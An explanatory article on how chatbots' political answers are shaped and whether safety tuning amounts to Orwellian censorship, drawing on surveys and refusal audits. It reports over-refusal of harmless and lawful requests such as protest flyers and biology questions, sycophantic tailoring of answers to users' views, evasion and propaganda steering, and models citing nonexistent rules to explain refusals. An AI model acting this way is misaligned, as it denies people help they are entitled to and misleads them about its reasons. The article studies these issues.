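# Content restriction and political neutrality in AI chatbots, and the charge that safety tuning creates an Orwellian information environment

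## How a chatbot's political answers are shaped

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary prose. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic and Grok from xAI. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. People ask chatbots about tariffs, candidates and abortion as well as recipes, homework and computer code, and the company behind each chatbot decides which requests it declines and how it handles the rest. Some critics call the result Orwellian, after George Orwell, whose novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes a state that controls what its citizens can read and say. Their main target is safety tuning, the training that teaches a model to decline or limit answers its developer considers harmful. But safety tuning is only one of at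 least nine things that shape a political answer before it reaches the user.

### How many people ask

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of more than 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google, though the two firms count activity differently. Surveys give firmer figures for the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that 49 per cent used a chatbot and 24 per cent did so daily. Far more adults used ChatGPT (44 per cent) and Gemini (24 per cent) than Grok (8 per cent) or Claude (6 per cent).

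News is a minor but growing use of chatbots. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15 per cent of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes by August 2026, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent preferred to get it that way. Far more people see text from a language model without opening a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77 per cent come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

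Published estimates of how many US adults use AI for election information vary widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study from the Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a range of 8 to 40 per cent, "depending on how you ask". The low figure comes from Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), and is the share who said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. That question is narrow because it covers only chatbots, one set of elections and current use. The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Center for Information Technology Policy describes it as the share who "have used AI" for election-related information, which would include someone who made a single query months earlier.

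Other polls produce higher figures when the question is broader. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked in April about politics in general, and roughly 56 per cent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about it, which leaves more than 40 per cent who do so at least occasionally. Counting infrequent use also raises the figure. Haner's 15 per cent for news becomes 35 per cent when people who answered "rarely" are included. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May survey by the polling firm Change Research in which 15 per cent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Pew's 8 per cent is probably the best guide to how many Americans deliberately consulted a chatbot about the midterms as they approached. The figures near 40 per cent are closer to a count of everyone who has ever tried it.

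*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey, says that 76 per cent of those who used chatbots this way looked for candidates' positions, 71 per cent checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40 per cent asked for suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. Records of actual conversations suggest more routine use. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe work by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler on queries to Grok and on ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. Political questions made up between 5 and 18 per cent of the total, and most asked for plain facts.

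"Should abortion be legal?" is a question of the rarer kind. No fact settles it, so any reply the chatbot gives depends on choices somebody made. The table lists where those choices affect the reply.

| Layer | Who decides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, who picks and filters the sources | Very little beyond general descriptions |
| Instruction tuning | Staff and contractors who write example replies | Scattered examples in technical reports |
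| Preference training | Raters, human or AI, who follow the developer's guide | Rater instructions for a few early systems |
| Safety tuning | The developer | The usage policy, and the refusals themselves |
| Written rules | The developer | The published text, but not every internal policy |
| System prompt | The operator, meaning whoever runs the product | Usually nothing |
| Filters | The developer or the operator | A blocked or altered reply, rarely the reason |
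| Web search | The developer, who chooses the search tool, and the sites it finds | The links, where the product shows them |
| Personalization | The developer, who designs it, and the user, whose history feeds it | One's own settings and answers, nobody else's |

### What training puts into the model

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In Timoneda's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" is likely to continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as a quiz sheet would. Given "Should abortion be legal?", it might produce more survey questions, a student essay or an argument from an internet forum. The model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, based on the text the developer collected, and has no single position on abortion.

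Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, a sociological study of how companies tune their models, notes that many training datasets remain centred on English and appear to favour values specific to the United States. The language of a question can also affect a chatbot's political answers. Timoneda cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, gave significantly different answers on abortion when researchers asked in Polish or Swedish. The most likely explanation is that people who write in those languages argue about abortion differently, though uneven tuning across languages could produce the same pattern.

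Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. People write example requests with good replies, and further training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, until it responds in the same way. In the studies that Timoneda cites, about 13,000 pairs, and in one case only 1,000, were enough for a model to follow instructions it had not been trained on. So a small set of replies that answer moral questions by surveying both sides could lead the model to answer questions about abortion the same way, even if none of the replies mentions abortion.

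Preference training then makes some of the answers that the assistant can already give more likely than others. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, the model wrote between four and nine answers to each prompt, and human raters ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so even one prompt can provide a lot of information about the raters' preferences. OpenAI used some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts those preferences and scores new answers. OpenAI then trained the assistant to give answers with high scores. Developers now use AI raters for part of this work, which makes it cheaper.

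Suppose raters rank four answers to a question about abortion: one argues for legal access, one argues for a ban, one sets out both cases, and one declines to discuss it. The model learns to give whichever type the raters tend to rank first, and training can turn a small majority among raters into a near-uniform answer, even if the raters have no political intent. Raters also tend to reward agreement, so models learn to side with beliefs the user has already expressed, which researchers call sycophancy. A user who mentions going to an anti-abortion march may get a different reply from one who mentions volunteering at an abortion clinic.

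Outsiders mostly have to guess what the raters' instructions contain today. Zajko could study the guides that OpenAI and Anthropic published for early systems, but found that both companies have become quite secretive about development since 2022.

Safety tuning uses the same techniques, example replies and ranked answers, for a narrower purpose. The standard example is training a model to refuse requests for help building a bomb. In this sense, safety tuning has little to do with whether abortion should be legal, since an opinion on the law gives nobody a dangerous capability. But a developer might well train the model to limit its answer when a user asks for instructions on performing an abortion at home.

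Companies use the word "safety" much more loosely. According to Zajko, developers have used it to cover weapons and crime, but also inaccurate statements, sexual content, medical and legal advice, stereotypes and political influence. He argues that it often refers more to protecting the company from scandal than to protecting the user. He has a point about the commercial motive, and the loose usage makes it easy to blame safety tuning for everything a tuned model does. But a reply on abortion may lean left because of the training text or the raters' preferences, and a reply that takes no side may come from a rule about objectivity, and removing every safety refusal would leave these influences in place.

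### The written rules

The examples and rankings reflect some idea of what a good answer is. OpenAI publishes its version as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Raters apply such rules and their own judgement to tens of thousands of prompts.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules from defaults. Users and outside developers cannot override hard rules, most of which are prohibitions concerning catastrophic risk, physical harm or lawbreaking. Defaults can be changed, but objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction overrides. The chatbot should therefore give a balanced account when a user asks whether abortion should be legal, but argue one side if the user asks for the strongest case against abortion.

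The February 2025 version of the Spec also treats political balance and protection against political harm as separate matters, with different people entitled to change each. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the default for balance as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists that default among the rules that users can change, and places a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views outside the user-level section.

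Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can comment but have no vote. Because the Spec is public, they can check whether the models follow it, which they do imperfectly. OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind the text or teach something that contradicts it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average of 79 per cent, with lower marks for GPT-4.1 on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

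### What the product adds

After training, the operator of a chatbot can still shape its answers through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. A single line, such as "do not give opinions on contested political issues", can make a model list arguments where it would otherwise have argued a case. The operator can change that line in minutes without retraining the model. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. The promise does not bind other companies that build chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the Spec allows those companies to set a point of view within the safety limits.

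Filters work outside the model. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, can block a request before the model receives it. Another can change an answer before the user sees it. If a chatbot answers the abortion question with a stock apology, the model may never have received the question.

When a chatbot uses web search, the product sends a query to a search tool and passes the resulting pages to the model, which writes its answer from them. This is useful for a question about abortion law, because statutes and court rulings change after training ends. The answer also depends on whether the top results come from a medical association, a newspaper or a campaign group.

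Chatbots can tailor their answers to the user. ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations, including details the user never asked it to keep. Even with memory off, models can often receive the user's full name, approximate location and usage data, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy. The political effect measured so far is small. In the centre's preliminary results from 160 users, switching memory on moved answers about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the user's own party.

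Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, or API, which lets their software send text straight to the model. This is convenient, but it bypasses the instructions, search tools and memory that come with the consumer product. A researcher who asks about abortion through the API may therefore record an answer that no ChatGPT user would get. The Princeton team avoided this problem by asking its questions through participants' own accounts.

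Timoneda found that, on abortion, OpenAI's system took a position and matched it to the user, while Google's Gemma declined to take one for any user. Outside observers usually cannot tell which layer produced such behaviour, because developers disclose only part of the process.

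## What the charge of an Orwellian information environment claims

People who call chatbots Orwellian often disagree about what is wrong with them. Some object to a company's politics, while others fear what a government could force the company to do. Orwell (1946), in *Politics and the English Language and other essays*, complained that "fascism" had come to mean only "something not desirable". "Orwellian" can easily lose its meaning in the same way, so it helps to start with what Orwell described.

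### What Orwell described

The novel *1984* (Orwell, 1949) is set in Oceania, where a single Party rules. Its Ministry of Truth produces the newspapers, films, textbooks and novels. Winston Smith works in the Ministry's Records Department, where he rewrites old newspapers. In one case the leader, Big Brother, had predicted an enemy offensive in North Africa and quiet in South India, and the opposite happened. Winston changes the printed speech so that it predicts what actually happened. Other workers reprint the issue, destroy the original and file the new copy in its place, so nobody can later prove that anything changed.

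The Party is also replacing English with Newspeak, a language whose vocabulary shrinks every year. In the novel's appendix, the word "free" survives only in sentences such as "This dog is free from lice", which leaves no word for political freedom. A speaker could still say that Big Brother is "ungood" but would lack the words to argue the point. The aim is to make dissent unthinkable, "at least so far as thought is dependent on words".

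The Party backs this up with surveillance and punishment. Its members live with a telescreen, a device that both broadcasts propaganda and monitors the room, and they never know when the Thought Police are looking. Winston expects death, or at least 25 years in a labour camp, if they find his diary. The state has also closed all other channels of communication. According to a forbidden book that Winston reads, this made "complete uniformity of opinion on all subjects" possible for the first time. However, the Party demands that uniformity only of its own members. It is not interested in the opinions of the "proles", who make up about 85 per cent of the population, and keeps them occupied with crime stories, astrology and sentimental machine-composed songs.

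Orwell had already written about a freer society in *The Prevention of Literature* (1946). He argues that totalitarian rule requires "the continuous alteration of the past", but he names press lords, film magnates and bureaucrats as the immediate enemies of truthfulness in England. As an example, he says the British press hardly mentioned the large number of Soviet citizens who changed sides and fought for Germany, though many journalists knew about them. He attributes this silence to sympathy for the Soviet Union among writers, not to a censor's order. He also thought that a single taboo could cripple a writer's mind, because any thought, followed freely, may lead to the forbidden one.

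### What a chatbot could resemble

A chatbot could plausibly resemble the Records Department. A company can give every user a new account of an event by changing the system prompt once. A chatbot writes each answer afresh and leaves no back issues as a newspaper does, so someone who suspects that last month's answer was different can check only if a user saved a copy. But the company cannot alter or destroy the records in libraries and newspaper archives, and Winston's forgeries worked only because the Ministry destroyed every other copy.

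The comparison with the telescreen also has some merit, because a chatbot receives as well as transmits, and its operator may store years of a user's questions. A company acting alone can do little worse to a user than close the account, so the danger depends on whether a state can obtain those records and punish people for them. That has more to do with law and policing than with how developers tune the model.

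Newspeak is a poorer match, because a chatbot that refuses to write a sentence leaves the user free to write it. Chatbots may still have a weaker effect on thought, since people who let one draft their letters may adopt its phrasing and then its assumptions. Orwell warned that ready-made phrases will "think your thoughts for you". In *The Prevention of Literature* he imagined machines writing books along broad lines planned by bureaucrats, which is closer to a chatbot and its written rules than anything in the Newspeak appendix.

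### Safety as a cover for politics

The complaint with the most political weight in the United States is that developers use safety as a cover for left-wing views. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative campaign group, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused AI designers of "building a censorship machine" and called it "100 percent intentional". Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything", including education and government, so he thinks its biases will matter far more than those of social media. David Sacks, Donald Trump's pick for AI adviser, wrote "Make Orwell Fiction Again" when he shared a clip of Andreessen's remarks.

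Sacks returned to the theme in a podcast episode from Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, dated 3 November 2025 (*David Sacks*, 2025). The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him on "Orwellian AI" that "rewrites history in real time to serve a current political agenda".

MRC Free Speech America cites images of George Washington as a black man generated by Google's Gemini. The images distorted history, but anyone could check them against a portrait of Washington, which would be impossible in Orwell's Oceania. They are also weak evidence of intent, because a developer who only wanted more variety in pictures of doctors could get the same result from a crude instruction. Andreessen may be right that somebody chose the instruction, but he would also need to show that they meant it to produce false images.

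Sacks was also a White House official when he gave the interview. If a government tells companies which slant to remove, it takes on some of the power that Orwell feared, even if the slant is real.

### Alignment as censorship

The same fear exists on the left. In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, an essay for the technology newsletter Reboot, Wang and Göksel imagine ChatGPT refusing an American who urgently needs help with abortion care. Writing early in Trump's second term, they thought his administration was likely to press companies over their chatbots' answers on reproductive health, gender and immigration.

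Wang and Göksel define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states and corporations. This definition includes filtering training text, training a model to refuse and writing a restrictive system prompt. They concede that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable", but they insist on the word because "alignment", the field's name for making AI systems behave as people intend, makes the practice sound good by definition. In their view, safety researchers worry about models or users becoming too powerful and overlook the companies that already control the models and the states that can pressure those companies.

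They expect censorship of chatbots to be worse than censorship of social media. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, but a company whose model writes the text may not be protected, which gives it a reason to refuse too much. They note that Instagram users could share lock-picking diagrams when ChatGPT would refuse to help with the subject. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can offer an alternative, and hardly anyone can retrain a model to check what its developer says about it. Developers also train new models partly on text from older ones, which can pass restrictions on to the new ones.

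The claim that all alignment is censorship goes too far. Its proponents acknowledge that the same training makes a model's output coherent enough to use, and teaching a model to answer a question instead of continuing a quiz sheet suppresses nobody's ideas. Their definition of censorship also covers both a refusal to explain bomb-making and a refusal to discuss a massacre, so calling a refusal censorship doesn't show whether to oppose it. But their point about who holds the power is still valid without the label, as is their demand for transparency reports and a way to appeal.

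### A censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make the most careful version of the case in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They write as members of the alignment field and start from a common definition of alignment as making AI systems follow "human intentions and values". The definition does not specify whose intentions. A method that trains a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can train it just as well to withhold a historical fact or a political opinion. Developers can also use the method to distort answers without withholding them, which Ball and Hackemann call manipulation.

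Since all tuning suppresses or alters something, they need a test for misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors and harms users who can neither see nor contest the decision.

Ball and Hackemann worry about misuse by governments and developers. The available methods differ in the resources they require and how deeply they change the model. Filtering the training text takes enormous resources, but the model never learns what the filter removed. Preference training takes fewer resources and its effects persist, though people can sometimes undo or evade them. A system prompt takes the fewest resources but leaves the model's knowledge intact. Ball and Hackemann cite China's content rules and Elon Musk's changes to Grok as evidence that misuse has begun.

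They want alignment research to continue, and propose outside audits, standard tests for suppressed information and competition among many models. A libertarian might go further and argue that AI companies should not inspect requests, just as Microsoft does not inspect every document that people write in Word. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) are a kind of "freedom insurance". Ball and Hackemann answer that models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists, and that the potential harm grows as AI systems act with less supervision.

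Ball and Hackemann also consider whether they have exaggerated the risk. They admit that a government that wants to censor AI can ban a chatbot. But a ban is conspicuous and deprives the country of a useful tool, whereas a tuned chatbot stays useful and hides what it leaves out. Better alignment methods make tuning more attractive, because a crude keyword filter also blocks a lot of harmless text. Another objection is that courts and regulators in democracies prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann reply that this requires states willing and able to enforce the law. They add that in the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop the government from imposing censorship but might partly protect a company that manipulates its own model.

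Censors could use alignment methods, and some actors have used them that way, but this does not show that the ordinary refusals of ChatGPT or Claude amount to censorship.

### The argument in five premises

None of these critics sets out the whole argument, but the charge that safety tuning creates an Orwellian information environment needs five premises.

| Premise | Evidence that would defeat it |
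|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots restrict or slant political content substantially. | Audits of consumer products, using questions people really ask, find few refusals and equal help for mirrored requests from opposing sides. |
| 2. Tuning is the cause, and safety tuning in particular. | Base models show the same slant, or the slant remains after researchers remove the safety tuning alone. |
| 3. A few actors control the tuning and can change it unseen. | Many independent developers supply the answers people read, or outsiders reliably detect changes within days. |
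| 4. Users cannot readily leave. | Dissatisfied users do switch, and they find alternatives that work as well and answer differently. |
| 5. People's beliefs or speech change as a result. | Long experiments with realistic use find no lasting difference in what people believe or are willing to write. |

The full charge requires all five premises to be true, which makes it harder to prove than it sounds. If someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The premises are probably not independent, since people with no alternatives may be easier to influence, and this would raise the figure somewhat.

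A critic who gives up one premise may still have a serious complaint. If the slant comes from the training text rather than safety tuning, the public still gets slanted answers, but removing the refusals will not correct them. Even if nobody's beliefs change, a company that hides a fact has still wronged the person who asked for it.

The fourth premise may hold for some users, even though opening a rival chatbot takes only a minute. Employees may have access only to the chatbot their employer has licensed, and people who read AI summaries in search results may never have chosen a chatbot. The fifth premise covers speech as well as belief because of what Orwell wrote about taboos. Users who expect a refusal may stop asking, and an experiment that measures only opinions would not detect this.

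### Three imagined cases

The closest case to the Ministry of Truth is a country where everyone uses the same chatbot and it gives them all the same flattering account of a disputed new tax cut. The resemblance is stronger if the company can revise that account overnight and nobody has kept the old answers. It also depends on what else people can read. If newspapers still print the critics' figures, the company is a biased and very powerful publisher. If the chatbot has displaced the newspapers, or a government has closed them, "Orwellian" is a fair description even without a Thought Police.

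If ten chatbots from rival companies, rather than one, all gave that same account, users would gain nothing by switching, so the competition that Ball and Hackemann recommend would not help. No single authority need be responsible, because the companies may have used similar training text and raters. This looks more like the British press in *The Prevention of Literature*, which left out awkward facts without a censor's order, than like the novel. But the chatbots would also agree if the account were accurate, so agreement alone is not evidence of slant. A critic needs an independent standard for what a fair account of the tax cut would contain.

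Finally, suppose that one chatbot serves the whole country, praising the tax cut to its supporters and condemning it to its opponents. The company has as much control as in the first case, but there is no official version and no uniformity of opinion. Few people change their minds, although many may become more certain. "Orwellian" describes this poorly as a form of censorship, and "sycophancy" is the better word. The case is more like the telescreen, because the company must collect or infer what each user thinks to tailor its answers, and a government could demand that record.

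## Refusal, evasion and censorship

The chatbots in the imagined cases about the tax cut always gave a full answer. Real chatbots may also decline, answer only in part or change the subject. An audit that counts only open refusals will understate how much chatbots restrict content, and it may rank them in the wrong order.

### From published bans to steering

The most visible restriction is a published ban, such as a usage policy that forbids campaign material, which might rule out a flyer for a protest against a tax cut. Anyone can read the policy in advance, though its scope may be unclear. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared the rules of eight developers. Seven ban hateful content, but only Mistral AI, a French company, lists exactly which groups its ban protects. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, bans "offensive" and "vulgar" text, which could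 cover a good deal of political satire.

After an open refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. A partial answer is easier to miss than a refusal, even for that person. If the chatbot designs a flyer but leaves out the name of the minister responsible, the user may not notice unless the chatbot mentions the omission.

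An evasive chatbot replies at length without doing what the user asked. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese model Kimi for help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city, it gave a practical plan. When they changed the request to Chinese cities, it left out the plan and pointed the user to official channels. Across the Chinese models they tested, 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese were evasive or heavily qualified, compared with only 2 per cent in English, so an audit in English would miss nearly all such replies.

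Steering is the least visible form of restriction, because the user gets a complete and confident answer that favours an approved account. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, both refuses and steers. Euronews (2026) describes a test by Policy Genome that put seven questions about Russian propaganda claims to six chatbots. An article by the test's author in the Kyiv Independent reports that Alice refused 86 per cent of the questions in English, or six of the seven, and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in the same share of its Russian answers. Counting only refusals would therefore make Alice look more open in Russian.

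### When a restriction is censorship

On the narrowest definition, only states censor. A state can imprison people for what they publish, whereas a company that declines to write a flyer leaves the user free to write it, much as a newspaper does when it rejects an article. The First Amendment likewise restricts only the government. This definition is clear and is consistent with a company's freedom to decide what its product writes. But it works badly when a company guesses what a government would like and acts before any official asks, because the user loses the same text as they would under a government order.

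Wang and Göksel's definition, which includes corporations, avoids that problem but is far too broad. A more defensible version counts only companies whose refusals users cannot easily get around, such as the maker of the only chatbot an employer allows. On this view, a refusal can stop being censorship when a rival launches a good alternative. That may sound odd, but competition law also holds dominant companies to stricter rules than small ones.

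A central question in human-rights law is whether a restriction is justified. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may limit that freedom only through a clear law, for one of a few listed aims such as public order or the rights of others, and only as far as the aim requires. The treaty binds states. Companies have a responsibility to respect the same rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but no court enforces those principles.

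The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, applies the treaty's tests to developers by accepting a public, detailed policy in place of a law. Seven companies had rules on hate speech and disinformation, but none clearly stated a legitimate aim for those rules. The think tank says it is uncertain how far these standards should apply to chatbots, because conversations with them are not public.

The table applies the three views to four requests that a chatbot might decline.

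| Request | Only states censor | Dominant companies can censor | Human-rights test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a nerve agent | Not censorship | Censorship, but of a kind almost everyone accepts | Justified if the refusal covers little else |
| A flyer for a lawful protest | Censorship only if a government demanded the refusal | Censorship if users have no good alternative | Unjustified |
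| An essay denying the Holocaust | Censorship only if a government demanded the refusal | Censorship if users have no good alternative | Depends on whether the essay would stir up hatred |
| Advice on whom to vote for | Not censorship | Not censorship if the chatbot still explains the candidates' positions | Justified on the same condition |

Holocaust denial is the hardest of these cases for the human-rights test. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, rejects general bans on mistaken opinions about the past. But in 1996 it upheld France's conviction of Robert Faurisson for denying that the Nazis murdered Jews in gas chambers, reasoning that his statements could strengthen antisemitism. A developer could reasonably follow the same line by having its chatbot decline to write a pamphlet for deniers but explain to a student what deniers claim and why historians reject it.

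Voting advice is an easier case, because a chatbot can decline to recommend a candidate without withholding facts. A filter that blocks every question containing a candidate's name would withhold facts, because it would also block questions about the candidate's record.

The human-rights test is the most useful of the three for judging chatbots, because it is the only one that distinguishes refusing to provide a nerve-agent recipe from refusing to write a flyer by whether the refusal is justified. It does not settle who should make a company comply.

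### Which governments chatbots will criticise

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published by the Oversight Board in July 2026, centres on the protest flyer. The Board is a panel of 20 experts that reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust and had no role in the research, though one of its models was among those tested.

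In March 2026 the Board put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for criticism of a political authority, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three required a yes or no answer on whether the authority had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The other two were for an argument justifying violence against the authority and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The researchers made each request five times about each of four authorities, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, in each of ten jurisdictions. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a response.

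Of the ten jurisdictions, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where it is legal to criticise any of these governments.

On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. The Board counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, so the figures include some evasion. It estimated that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain.

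The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the refusal rates for flyers and limericks in eight of the ten.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
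| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Claude Opus 4 refused often whichever country was the target, including nearly half the requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, so Google probably doesn't have a company-wide policy of shielding foreign rulers. GPT-5.2 refused almost a quarter of the requests, which may annoy a user who wants a flyer, but it treated both groups of governments alike, so its refusals aren't evidence of deference to autocrats.

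Models often justified their refusals with rules that do not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and once replied that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, which do not apply in Australia. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so these replies are poor evidence of why the models refused. They can still mislead users into thinking the company has an even-handed rule.

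The models declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time for both groups of governments, and they refused more than 90 per cent of the requests involving violence. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. Much of the advice against protest was about the user's safety, though it can look like deference. Of 232 replies that advised against protesting a restrictive government, 133 came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast and the two DeepSeek models seldom withheld an opinion, so they had the most influence on these results, which are much weaker evidence about Claude.

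The Board could not determine what caused the differences. It suggests that models may have picked up weak associations from their training text, later tuning may have had stronger effects, and some restrictions may be deliberate. Suzor, a Board member, thinks in *An Export We Don't Want*, his account of the study, that many of the effects could come from inadequate checks by developers rather than deliberate censorship. Either way, he argues, the result could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", because one country's restrictions limit users in another.

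The results for Taiwan support the idea that nobody planned this pattern. Taiwan protects political speech well, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan and 7.5 per cent of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Taiwanese law cannot explain the gap. More probably, the model had learned to treat anything close to China's territorial claims as sensitive.

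In a more tightly controlled experiment, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. They wrote matching requests about lawful, non-violent political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 22.9 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a democracy. Chinese models, which work under state content rules, showed a far wider gap. The American models also refused 15 per cent of requests for help organising people but only 0.5 per cent of requests to express an opinion. This fits the Oversight Board's finding that most models refused flyers more often than limericks.

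Concern for safety might justify warning someone who plans to hand out flyers in Bangkok, but it hardly justifies refusing a user in Brisbane, and even in Bangkok a warning would restrict the user less than a refusal. Most of these refusals would therefore fail the human-rights test, whatever caused them. Still, the restriction is narrow. Few people ask a chatbot for a protest flyer, and the Board used an API with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, not the consumer chatbots.

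Chatbots can also refuse plain questions, and which ones they refuse may depend on the user's language. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) put political questions to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google's own search engine had the information. Its refusals largely matched the instructions that Russian authorities had issued to Yandex, according to leaked data, but this does not show that Google was following them. Bard's safeguards withheld accurate information about Putin, yet it was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about his opponents. The researchers later found that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

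The Oversight Board wants developers to disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage from training to the finished product. It also wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights, look for restrictions their models have learned by accident, and share what they know with companies that build on those models. When a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, the Board wants the chatbot to tell the user and name the jurisdiction. This is feasible for a deliberate filter but much harder for an association the model has absorbed from its training text, because the developer may not know it exists. Tang (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that several AI companies did not immediately respond to questions about the study.

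### Refusing harmless requests

The refused flyers are a political example of over-refusal, the refusal of lawful and harmless requests. Researchers usually measure over-refusal with questions that only look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. OR-Bench, a widely used test, has 80,000 such prompts in ten categories. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) builds on it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses a smaller selection of the prompts, a second model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, in which the model dodges the request. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies labelled as either kind of refusal.

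Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 prompts from ten public collections through six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered nearly every prompt in the classic over-refusal tests. When Jordan sent refused prompts again, each model sometimes answered what it had refused before, so a single screenshot of a refusal is weak evidence that a model has a rule against answering.

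Models refuse specialists much more often. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, found that models refused 30.2 per cent of prompts overall, and three models refused more than half of those written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent of the harmless prompts and 51.9 per cent of the borderline ones, so it was probably reacting to the subject more than to the danger. Claiming official backing may not help, since *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority.

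In these refusals, safety tuning does its intended job badly. A ban on helping with biological weapons passes the human-rights test only if it is narrow, and one that leads a chatbot to refuse half of all legitimate questions is too broad. The refusals affect scientists and lawyers, however, and do little to support the charge that chatbots control what the public thinks about politics.

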